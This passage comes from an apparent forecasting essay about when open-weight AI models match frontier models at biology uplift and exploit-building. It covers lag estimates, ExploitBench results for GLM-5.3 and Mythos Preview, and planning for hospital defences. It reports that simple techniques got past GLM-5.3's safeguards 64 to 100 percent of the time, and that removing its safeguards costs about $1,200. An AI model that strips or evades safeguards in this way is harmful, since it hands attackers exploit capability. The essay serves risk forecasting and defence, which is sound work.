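Epoch AI measured its lag of 6 to 12 months from the frontier, so it already covers the full delay between the closed model and the small open-weight model. Adding the lag for large open-weight models would count part of that delay twice. The sum would be 9 to 22 months, which puts the lapse on home computers between February 2026 and March 2027. The late end of that range is ten months too late.

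Working in stages requires a different second number, the time from a large open-weight model to a small one that matches it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 about two months after GLM-5.2's release. If two months were typical, the stages would add up to between 5 and 12 months, close to Epoch AI's direct measurement, but one pair of models is not enough evidence that it is typical.

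The mistake is easy to miss. An older Epoch AI estimate of the lag for open-weight models of any size was 5 to 22 months, and a forecaster who got 9 to 22 months by adding might take it as confirmation.

### Starting from shown uplift

The novice biology question has a stricter threshold, a gain of at least 10 percentage points in a laboratory trial. The trial with 153 novices found no gain close to that size from mid-2025 models, so a frontier model that helps this much, if one exists yet, probably came later.

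Other research doesn't give the date when weak capability stops protecting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two studies from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found that language models did not significantly improve the planning of biological attacks. In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey found that current models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. The models may have improved between the two studies, but the studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so a forecaster can't calculate the date from them.

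The forecaster therefore has to replace the date with a spread of probabilities. The numbers below are invented to show the method, and describe three people with different views about when a frontier model first gives novices 10 points of uplift:

| When a frontier model crosses | Early view | Middle view | Late view |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 2027 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
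| 2028 | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| 2029 or 2030 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| After 2030, or never | 10% | 25% | 60% |

The late view has some support among forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report their predictions for repeats of the trial with newer models in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 7 percent of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. In the original trial, 6.6 percent of novices succeeded without models. If that rate stays the same, a gain of 10 points would require 16.6 percent of novices with models to succeed. At least three-quarters of the forecasters predicted 15 percent or less for 2030.

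Some evidence also supports the early view. Novices with models from the summer of 2025 already did better than novices without them on most steps of the laboratory work, and models have improved a great deal since then.

The formula now works on probabilities:

chance of lapse by a given date = chance that a frontier model crosses by (that date − lag − delay)

For a novice using a hosted service, with a lag of 6.5 months (the middle of the range) and a delay of half a month, the protection lapses seven months after a frontier model crosses the threshold. For it to lapse by the end of 2028, a frontier model has to cross by the end of May that year. On the middle view, the chance of that is 20 + 20 + (5/12 × 15), or about 46 percent.

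Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters:

| Input changed from the middle case | Chance of lapse by end of 2028 | Median date of lapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | March 2029 |
| Crossing date, early view | 71% | December 2027 |
| Crossing date, late view | 14% | After July 2031 |
| Lag of 3 months | 51% | December 2028 |
| Lag of 10 months | 42% | July 2029 |
| Elicitation, 3 months earlier | 50% | December 2028 |
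| Elicitation, 3 months later | 43% | June 2029 |
| Delay of a month | 46% | April 2029 |

Varying the crossing date moves the median by more than three and a half years, while varying the lag across its whole range moves it by seven months. Restricting the novice to a home computer, with a lag of 9 months, lowers the chance only from 46 to 43 percent. For this question, a forecaster would learn far more from one good trial with current models than from another measurement of how far open-weight models trail, which is the subject of much of the public argument.

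The date depends on the size of the required uplift nearly as much as on the view of progress. The median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected rise by one point a year. If that trend continued, a frontier model would give 5 points of uplift around 2031 and 10 points around 2036. Both the forecast and its extension are crude, but they show that setting the threshold at 10 points instead of 5 when writing the question can move the date by about five years.

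The question resolves on a published trial, so the forecast also has to allow time to run and publish one. The trial with 153 novices took nearly eight months from the first session to publication. For a similar trial to be published by the end of 2028, the unguarded model has to be available by about the start of May 2028, and the frontier model has to cross the threshold by about the start of October 2027. On the middle view, this lowers the chance of a yes from 46 to 35 percent, before accounting for the chance that nobody runs the trial.

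### Two statements about December 2026

Based on the calculation from Anthropic's precaution, people can probably now download or rent an unguarded model about as capable as the one for which Anthropic first couldn't rule out serious, sustained help with weapons. The ASL-3 rules on use target "extended, end-to-end" work on a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up.

Only the calculation from shown uplift could support the claim that a novice with one of these models is now much more likely to succeed in a laboratory. For the protection to have lapsed by early December 2026, a frontier model had to cross the threshold by early May. Spreading the middle view's 20 percent evenly from September 2025 to the end of 2026 gives a chance of about 10 percent that one did. The early view gives 20 percent and the late view 2 or 3 percent.

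So someone can consistently believe that the precautionary date passed months ago and that the protection against novices probably still holds. But the first calculation is not evidence for the second belief. The 10 percent is not reassuring either, because it is based on invented inputs and on a trial of models that are now more than a year old.

### Extending the line from open-weight scores

A forecaster can plot the scores of open-weight models over time and extend the line to the threshold, without using frontier models. The forecaster then doesn't need to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier or settle arguments about how to measure that lag.

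In Epoch AI's data on small models, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 47 percent on 17 September 2024 to 74 percent on 15 July 2025, or about 2.7 points a month. A forecaster who extended that trend in July 2025 would have predicted that a small model would reach Opus 4's 80 percent on 20 September 2025, two months before the earliest date from the formula. Gemma 4 had passed 80 percent by April 2026, but another small model may have done so earlier, so we can't tell from Gemma 4 which method came closer.

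The straight line soon breaks down, because it reaches 100 percent at the start of May 2026. Qwen3.8 27B, released that August, scored 90.5 percent. A better method extends a curve that flattens out near the top, by drawing the line through the log-odds of the scores:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

This curve, fitted to the same two scores, reaches 80 percent in October 2025 and predicts 93 percent for the day Qwen3.8 came out. The prediction is impressively close for a curve through two points, and some of that accuracy must be luck.

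The method fails for biology for a more basic reason, which is that it needs a threshold score, and nobody knows what exam score would indicate that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. Extending the trend line makes more sense where the test closely resembles the harm. Doing so also assumes that open-weight developers will keep publishing at the same pace, but a policy change at two or three companies could alter that pace.

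### Asking people who should know

A forecaster who has no good measurement can ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then how that chance would change if AI gained various abilities.

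The median expert gave 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent assuming a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of experiments. Most participants didn't expect a model to do that until after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, then found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. Most participants were therefore wrong by more than five years on a question with a clear answer, which is a serious reason not to use such forecasts for the first term of the formula.

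The 77 forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial made the opposite mistake. Their median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent with both the internet and models. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with forecasts of 8 and 16 percent. Virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent, but the groups of forecasters were small and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

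Together, the two surveys suggest that people underestimate how quickly models pass written tests and overestimate how much passing them helps somebody in a laboratory. These errors would partly cancel in a forecast that inferred real uplift from exam results, but only by luck, and forecasters can't count on the errors staying the same size.

The risk estimates also look inconsistent, as though people thought the virology test mattered a lot until a model passed it. In the 2025 study, the experts' median risk estimate was five times higher if a model matched the virologists. A model did match them, yet the median forecaster in the later survey still put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the later panel was a different mix of people and its definition was slightly broader.

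After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without, which raised the median to 0.7 percent. So the forecasters think such a trial is informative, but a fivefold gain in laboratory success only roughly doubled their estimate of the risk.

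*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model of the risk instead of a survey and gets a steeper rise. It estimates that if AI let another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would increase from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent.

These figures don't tell us when weak capability will stop protecting us, because the chance of an epidemic also depends on how many people want to cause one and how good the defences are. Some of the reassuring estimates also assume that models without safeguards stay weak. The experts in the 2025 study thought safeguards could reverse most of the increase in risk, but those safeguards included a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed.

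### Predicting how an attack will happen

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* instead makes nine predictions and presents two hypothetical scenarios. It focuses on mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a first major attack.

Stephen Casper, one of the authors, says in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The authors took these figures from some of the laws on frontier AI. This threshold is far lower than the 100,000 deaths in the institute's surveys, so an attack could prove the Belfer Center's authors right or wrong without affecting the epidemic forecasts.

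Casper expects that the model used in a very large attack will be either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. Investigators could check this prediction, and it would be wrong if the attackers had used a well-guarded commercial service. But it would be right whether the attackers had tricked a poorly safeguarded chatbot or used a model without safeguards, and only the second case would be evidence that weak capability no longer protects against such models.

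Predictions like this are most useful for choosing the formula's inputs. If investigators found that a group had used a large model through a hosted service, a forecaster should use the lag for large open-weight models rather than the lag for models that fit on a home computer. If the group had used a chatbot with weak safeguards, the relevant lag would be close to zero, because the attackers wouldn't have had to wait for published weights.

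## Checking the calculation against hacking in 2026

The biology forecast could take years to resolve, but events in hacking have already tested the same calculation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a closed model that could build attacks its predecessors couldn't. By the end of August anyone could download an open-weight model with nearly the same ability, about when the formula would have predicted. How much damage followed is much less clear.

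### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company was worried by the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

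Carlini and colleagues also mention Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model one evening for a serious exploit and had a complete, working one by morning. This is an anecdote, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. Still, it is closer to demonstrated uplift than the precautionary triggers in biology were.

This makes the first term of the formula easy to fill in. The date when a frontier model crosses the threshold for building exploits falls in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, whereas for biology it could fall almost anywhere in a decade. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview a step change and says this was a main reason for its careful release.

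### The predicted window and the actual date

Adding each published lag to 7 April gives a window for the first open-weight equal:

| Lag | Predicted window | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, published July 2026: 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | Correct |
| AISI, models from 2025: 6 to 10 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 | Nearly six weeks too late |
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025: 1.1 to 5.3 months | Around 10 May to mid-September 2026 | Correct |

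Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. If we take 28 August as the release date, the lag was 143 days, or 4.7 months. The next term, the delay until an unguarded copy appeared, was about three days, since Abliteration began selling its version on 31 August.

The forecast deserves only modest credit for this. AISI published its estimate of 4 to 7 months in July, so nobody outside the institute could have used it in April, and AISI had said it did not predict this jump. Epoch AI's estimate was available in April, but it measures general ability and uses a lenient rule for when a model has caught up. A three-month window also isn't very hard to hit. Somebody who thought the date equally likely to fall anywhere in the two years after April would have given it a one-in-eight chance of falling in AISI's window.

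### How ExploitBench works

All of this assumes that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. The main evidence comes from ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. As CAISI explains, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading and writing memory at will, to running any code the attacker chooses.

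The score is the percentage of these signs that a model achieves across all 41 flaws. Because the test gives partial credit, a model can score 20 percent without finishing any exploit.

Several organisations have run it. Z.ai's own figures come from a news agency report by Baptista and Chen. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives CAISI's September result and one from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British AISI.

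| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CAISI, July | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI, July | 40.7% |
| Mythos Preview | CAISI, July | 57.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, August | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September | About 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | 52.1% |
| Mythos 5 | Z.ai, August | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 scored higher than Mythos Preview in CAISI's two tests, but in September CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one. If the July score for Mythos Preview came from single tries, the comparison overstates how well GLM-5.3 did relative to Mythos Preview. It seems safer to say that GLM-5.3 scores in the fifties, close to Mythos Preview and far above GLM-5.2.

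Anthropic ran both models itself and counted only complete exploits. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent). A standard 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. That interval is too narrow, because the attempts presumably cover the same 41 flaws about ten times each and so aren't independent.

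In a second test, of 100 tasks, models had to take complete control of a program's execution in open-source projects. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent. These numbers are very small, but Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero, so GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview seem to have similar ability.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that releasing GLM-5.3 was dangerous, so its tests warrant some caution. But the scores from Z.ai and the two governments support the same conclusion, and Anthropic would also have had a commercial reason to show its own model further ahead.

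Forecasting hacking ability is a better test of the method because the outcome is not yet known. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of its June model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one should score about 78 percent on ExploitBench between October 2026 and January 2027. Lawfare argued in June for preparing for a more drastic change, in which everyone has a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Small models lag by 6 to 12 months, or perhaps 18 for long tasks, so the method predicts this between December 2026 and December 2027.

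### The test that nearly gave the opposite answer

On 2 October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had by then been public for about five weeks. The institute knew of reports that GLM-5.3 was better at attacks, so it ran the same test on that model. GLM-5.3 scored 3.8 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for GLM-5.2.

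This odd result occurred because, according to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading software on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings for how the test handled the model's reasoning, including whether the model got its earlier reasoning back at each step. GLM-5.3's score then rose to 52.1 percent. GLM-5.2 improved too, but only to 21.0 percent, almost exactly CAISI's figure. The institute doesn't know which of the three changes mattered most.

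A forecaster who relied on the first run would have thought that open-weight models were getting worse at building exploits. That run's score was too low by a factor of nearly 14, and the three-month correction for elicitation in the biology calculation would hardly cover an error that large. Reading the logs seems to have saved the evaluation, and the institute warns that failing under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

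In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of exploit on 8 of the 41 flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. According to 日本時事新聞, the whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 a task, and took just over 74 hours. The IT workers in the semi-skilled hacking question have $5,000, enough to pay for the run seven times.

The Japanese institute draws only cautious conclusions from this about real computers. The test runs V8 by itself, while a real browser adds protections such as a sandbox, which confines any code the attacker manages to run. The flaws were also already public, so the model's training data may have included explanations of them, or even exploits.

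The second concern is serious for GLM-5.3. Pogorelec reports that when the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined. In some of those runs the memory gave an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may not affect the comparison with Mythos Preview much. But it makes the scores less reliable as evidence of what either model can do with unfamiliar software.

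Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw nobody knew about. An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising. According to Vonk, the model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is a single case with a professional in charge, but it at least partly answers both of the Japanese institute's concerns.

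### Same base model, different training

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company credits all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. Axios adds that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise hacking tasks. Anthropic reached the same ability in a different way. Carlini and colleagues say nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to build exploits, and that the skill came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently.

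A forecast based on the size of the base model would have predicted no change between June and August. Extending the trend in the number of finished exploits would also have failed. GLM-5.2 finished none in the Japanese test, so there was no sign of a rise, but GLM-5.3 achieved full code execution on seven of the 41 flaws.

Partial credit gives more warning, because a model that scores 21 percent can already get partway through an exploit. But it still wouldn't have been enough to predict the date. The score more than doubled in the 73 days between the release of GLM-5.2 and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted so steep a rise from earlier open-weight results.

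The lag did better, probably because it reflects how long other developers take to match a leader by any means. But that also makes it an average of companies' decisions. If Z.ai had put the same training effort into office work, there might have been no open-weight equal by the end of November, and the forecast would have been wrong even though the technology was the same.

A professional attacker might not have had to wait for Z.ai. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since 16 June, and in principle another organisation could have privately trained them on hacking. It would have needed suitable practice environments, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. It might still have failed, since OpenAI's training of gpt-oss on hacking competitions in 2025 had improved that model very little. But it seems sensible to allow for a state having the ability up to two and a half months before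 the public release, just within the three months allowed for elicitation in the biology calculation.

### Other hacking skills have other lags

GLM-5.3 is closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of whether a model can review code, spot a vulnerability and confirm that it is real, Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Measured from June, the lag is less than three months. Z.ai also ran a timed test of attack development, in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Baptista and Chen give 181 and 247 for Mythos 5. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, which suggests that the tasks GLM-5.3 had left were ones it couldn't solve with more time.

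Z.ai also tested the model on real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the projects' maintainers agreed with the findings.

An earlier private test gives an even shorter lag. dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes an evaluation in which models had to rediscover and exploit flaws the company had already found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released in the spring, outperformed Opus 4.6, released only in February. The sample is small and unusual because it comes from the company's own past discoveries, but for some kinds of attack the lag may already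 have been close to zero.

Long attacks are at the other extreme. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a way into a simulated network, move between machines and recover from failures. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Closed models began making similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. AISI had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which lagged further behind closed models on whole networks than on separate tasks.

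A forecaster could therefore defend a lag of roughly two to eight months, depending on the skill. The 4.7-month figure is for building exploits from known flaws. Anthropic had singled out that skill in April, so the figure is the right one for scoring this forecast, but it would be a poor choice for predicting when a model can break into a company and steal its files unaided.

None of these tests measured uplift directly, because none compared people working with and without GLM-5.3. The semi-skilled hacking question is therefore still open.

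### Safeguards that hardly slowed anyone down

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular used Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.3, and the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

Three days is therefore an overestimate of the delay for many users, who could have used the original. Vonk estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200, far more than the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a smaller model in 2024. The $1,200 is slightly more than the novice's whole budget, but only one person has to pay it before everyone else can download the result.

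In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. By the definition used for biology, weak capability has stopped protecting against models without safeguards for at least one narrow ability, building exploits. The public can get models that will build exploits on request and are about as good at it as the model Anthropic had considered too risky for general release less than five months earlier.

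### The case that nothing much had happened

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued for most of the year that people exaggerate the danger of open-weight models. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, from October 2026, he pointed out that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. If an ability is as dangerous as Anthropic had suggested, we would expect some victims.

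Lambert had made a more general case soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to the summary in 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert argued that the critics were wrong to treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and wrong to assume that anyone who downloads the weights can match a model's real effectiveness without the computing power and tools to run it.

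The second complaint has proved fairly accurate about tools and less accurate about computing. Even the specialists at Japan's AI Safety Institute got almost nothing out of GLM-5.3 until they fixed three settings, and a less patient criminal might have given up. But the repair took weeks at most, anyone can copy a working setup, and hosted services now do the whole job for a monthly fee. A serious criminal could also easily afford $17 a task.

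Others expected trouble from weaker models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, joshuasaxe181906 argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so brilliant exploits would change it less than competent help with many tasks at once. On this view, one person who rarely intervenes could supervise a team of AI agents that break into networks, stay hidden and spread. If that is right, the protection that weak capability gave against ordinary crime lapsed before GLM-5.3, and looking for attacks that used that model in particular is the wrong check.

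### What happened in the autumn

Evidence of real attacks grew after Lambert wrote. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

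The release of GLM-5.3's weights just before September is one of several explanations that fit the timing. Kimi K3 had come out a month earlier, commercial services for unguarded models were opening, and the tools for running agents were improving. The British agency also mentioned resold access, and attacks that used it would have happened even if nobody had published any weights.

The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is some evidence for Lambert's view. If the attacks had relied on the rare skill that ExploitBench measures, many of them should have used unfamiliar exploits, which ordinary precautions often don't stop. The attacks the agency describes look much more like the result of the broad, competent help that joshuasaxe181906 had predicted.

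Figures from the security firm VulnCheck allow a rough check on another forecast. In late April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. According to the article, VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

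A steady share of a much larger total implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 in 2025. If defenders' AI had only found thousands of obscure bugs that attackers ignored, the share should have fallen. So Chmura's prediction looks right in direction. The figures don't show whether the attackers used AI, let alone an open-weight model.

### Why nobody can name the model

Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude to run their attacks, which it could do because they used its service, where it could see their requests. Someone running GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no such record with Z.ai or anybody else. Investigators find the malicious code and the traces of the break-in, but an exploit looks much the same whoever or whatever wrote it. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers, in which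 case tracing the server bill would lead investigators to another victim instead of the attacker.

The lack of traced attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a little arithmetic shows how weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each serious attack using GLM-5.3 had a 5 percent chance of being publicly traced to the model by mid-October, only about seven weeks after the weights came out. Then

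chance that nobody traces any attack = 0.95^(number of attacks)

The chance that no attack is traced is 77 percent with five attacks, 36 percent with 20, and below 1 percent with 100. On these assumptions, Lambert's observation is good evidence against many serious attacks in the first weeks, but almost no evidence against a few. If investigators can trace only one attack in a hundred, the chance that none of 100 attacks is traced rises to 37 percent.

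Attribution will probably improve as police seize servers and hosted services hand over records, but convictions often take years. A forecaster asking whether a model without safeguards caused a serious attack in 2026 should allow until at least 2028 for an answer. The question should also include the number of investigations in which investigators looked for evidence of a model, because otherwise a "no" could just mean that nobody checked.

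## Deciding what to do before the protection ends

Investigators may need until 2028 to establish whether a model without safeguards caused a serious attack in 2026. That is too late to start building defences, so anyone responsible for a hospital network or a vaccine stockpile has to act on a forecast.

### The adaptation buffer

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed frontier model and, some months later, in models that anyone can get. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this delay the adaptation buffer. While it lasts, people know roughly what wrongdoers will soon be able to do and still have time to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as more developers appear, so societies should also work on reducing the harm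 an ability does once it has spread.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. To limit who can build the most advanced models, a government can watch a small number of large computing clusters. But to stop anyone from getting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect. She therefore thinks a permanent ban on access would be ineffective and invasive.

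She does support temporary delays, because they lengthen the buffer. The other way to lengthen it is to forecast an ability earlier, so people start preparing sooner.

### When nine months of work has to begin

Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to replace its outdated computer systems, and open-weight models take four to seven months to match the frontier at hacking. The group can work out its deadline by rearranging the formula for the lapse:

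latest start = date a frontier model crosses the threshold + lag + delay until an unguarded copy appears − time the defence takes

The delay is only days for a popular model, so we can ignore it here. The group has to start five months before a frontier model crosses the threshold if the lag is four months, or two months before if the lag is seven. If it waits for the announcement, it will be exposed for two to five months.

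Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so by this calculation the group should have started between 7 November 2025 and 7 February 2026. An unguarded version of GLM-5.3 went on sale on 31 August, so the group actually needed to start by the end of November 2025. It is hard to see what would have persuaded them to start then. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, hardly ever turned a Firefox flaw into a working exploit. A group that started on the day of the announcement would still have a month of work left in early December 2026.

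So when a defence takes longer than the lag, somebody has to act on a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that starting now costs the hospital group $300,000 more than starting later, and that five months of exposure would cost it $2 million on average. Starting now is worthwhile if

chance that a frontier model crosses within five months × $2,000,000 > $300,000

This is true for any chance above 15 percent, so the group should start even if it thinks the crossing probably won't happen that soon.

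It also means that the median date of a forecast is a poor deadline. Under the middle view in the biology example, the median date of the lapse was March 2029. A planner who needed nine months to prepare a defence and aimed to finish by that date would start at the end of June 2028. By then, on the same view, there would be a 38 percent chance that the protection had already ended.

In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. That buffer is now over if it is calculated from Anthropic's precaution, but the laboratory trial suggests it may not have begun. Work on vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring is worth starting in either case, because they also help against natural outbreaks.

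The buffer can also be shorter than planned. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models the public already has much better at hacking. Z.ai did something close to this when it built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The company wrote on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

### Signs to watch

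On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). Adding the lag of four to seven months to that date gives a window from 7 December 2026 to 7 March 2027 for an open-weight model to match Astra. The window is probably a little early, because the lag is measured from a model's release and Astra wasn't out yet. But a defender could have put those dates in a calendar on the day of the announcement.

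Announcements like this are the earliest of five signs that should make a forecaster revisit a date:

| Sign | Where to find it | How early it warns | How it misleads | What should move the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier threshold announcement | Developers' system cards; news reports such as SiliconANGLE's | About one lag, so 3 to 10 months for large open-weight models | The company may only be taking a precaution | Shown ability fixes the crossing date; a precaution only makes an early date more likely |
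| New estimate of the lag | AISI, Epoch AI | Months, if no open-weight model has caught up yet | Methods and starting dates differ | A change of two months or more by the same method |
| Test of an edited model | Developers, government institutes, security companies | Weeks if done before release, otherwise none | Bad settings hide ability, and compliance can look like skill | An edited copy scores close to the frontier model that crossed |
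| Price of an unguarded hosted service | Price lists; news reports such as Mills's | None for people who could already run the model | The price doesn't reveal the base model | A service with a capable base model comes within the actor's budget |
| Incident report | Police, courts, cybersecurity agencies | None, and it may come years late | Nobody may be able to trace the model | A traced case shows that the protection has ended; silence counts only if investigators looked |

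AISI's own estimates of the lag for hacking have dropped since 2025. This is a like-for-like change, so it should bring a forecast forward by two or three months. Barry's figure is 6 to 7 months, but AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from a different test, so the higher figure is not a reason to push a date back.

Reassuring tests can go out of date quickly. In July, government institutes in the US and the UK jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and found that it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the AI education site deeplearning.ai, takes this result as a hint that "the alarm may exceed the threat". But about a month later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which succeeded on seven of the 41 tasks in the Japanese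 institute's corrected run. The Kimi K3 result was accurate for that model, but a forecast depends on the most capable open-weight model.

Avoiding refusals now costs a customer almost nothing extra. Mills reported a hosted service without the usual safeguards at $20 a month, while Z.ai's ordinary coding subscription starts at $18, though the two products aren't identical.

### What each measure buys

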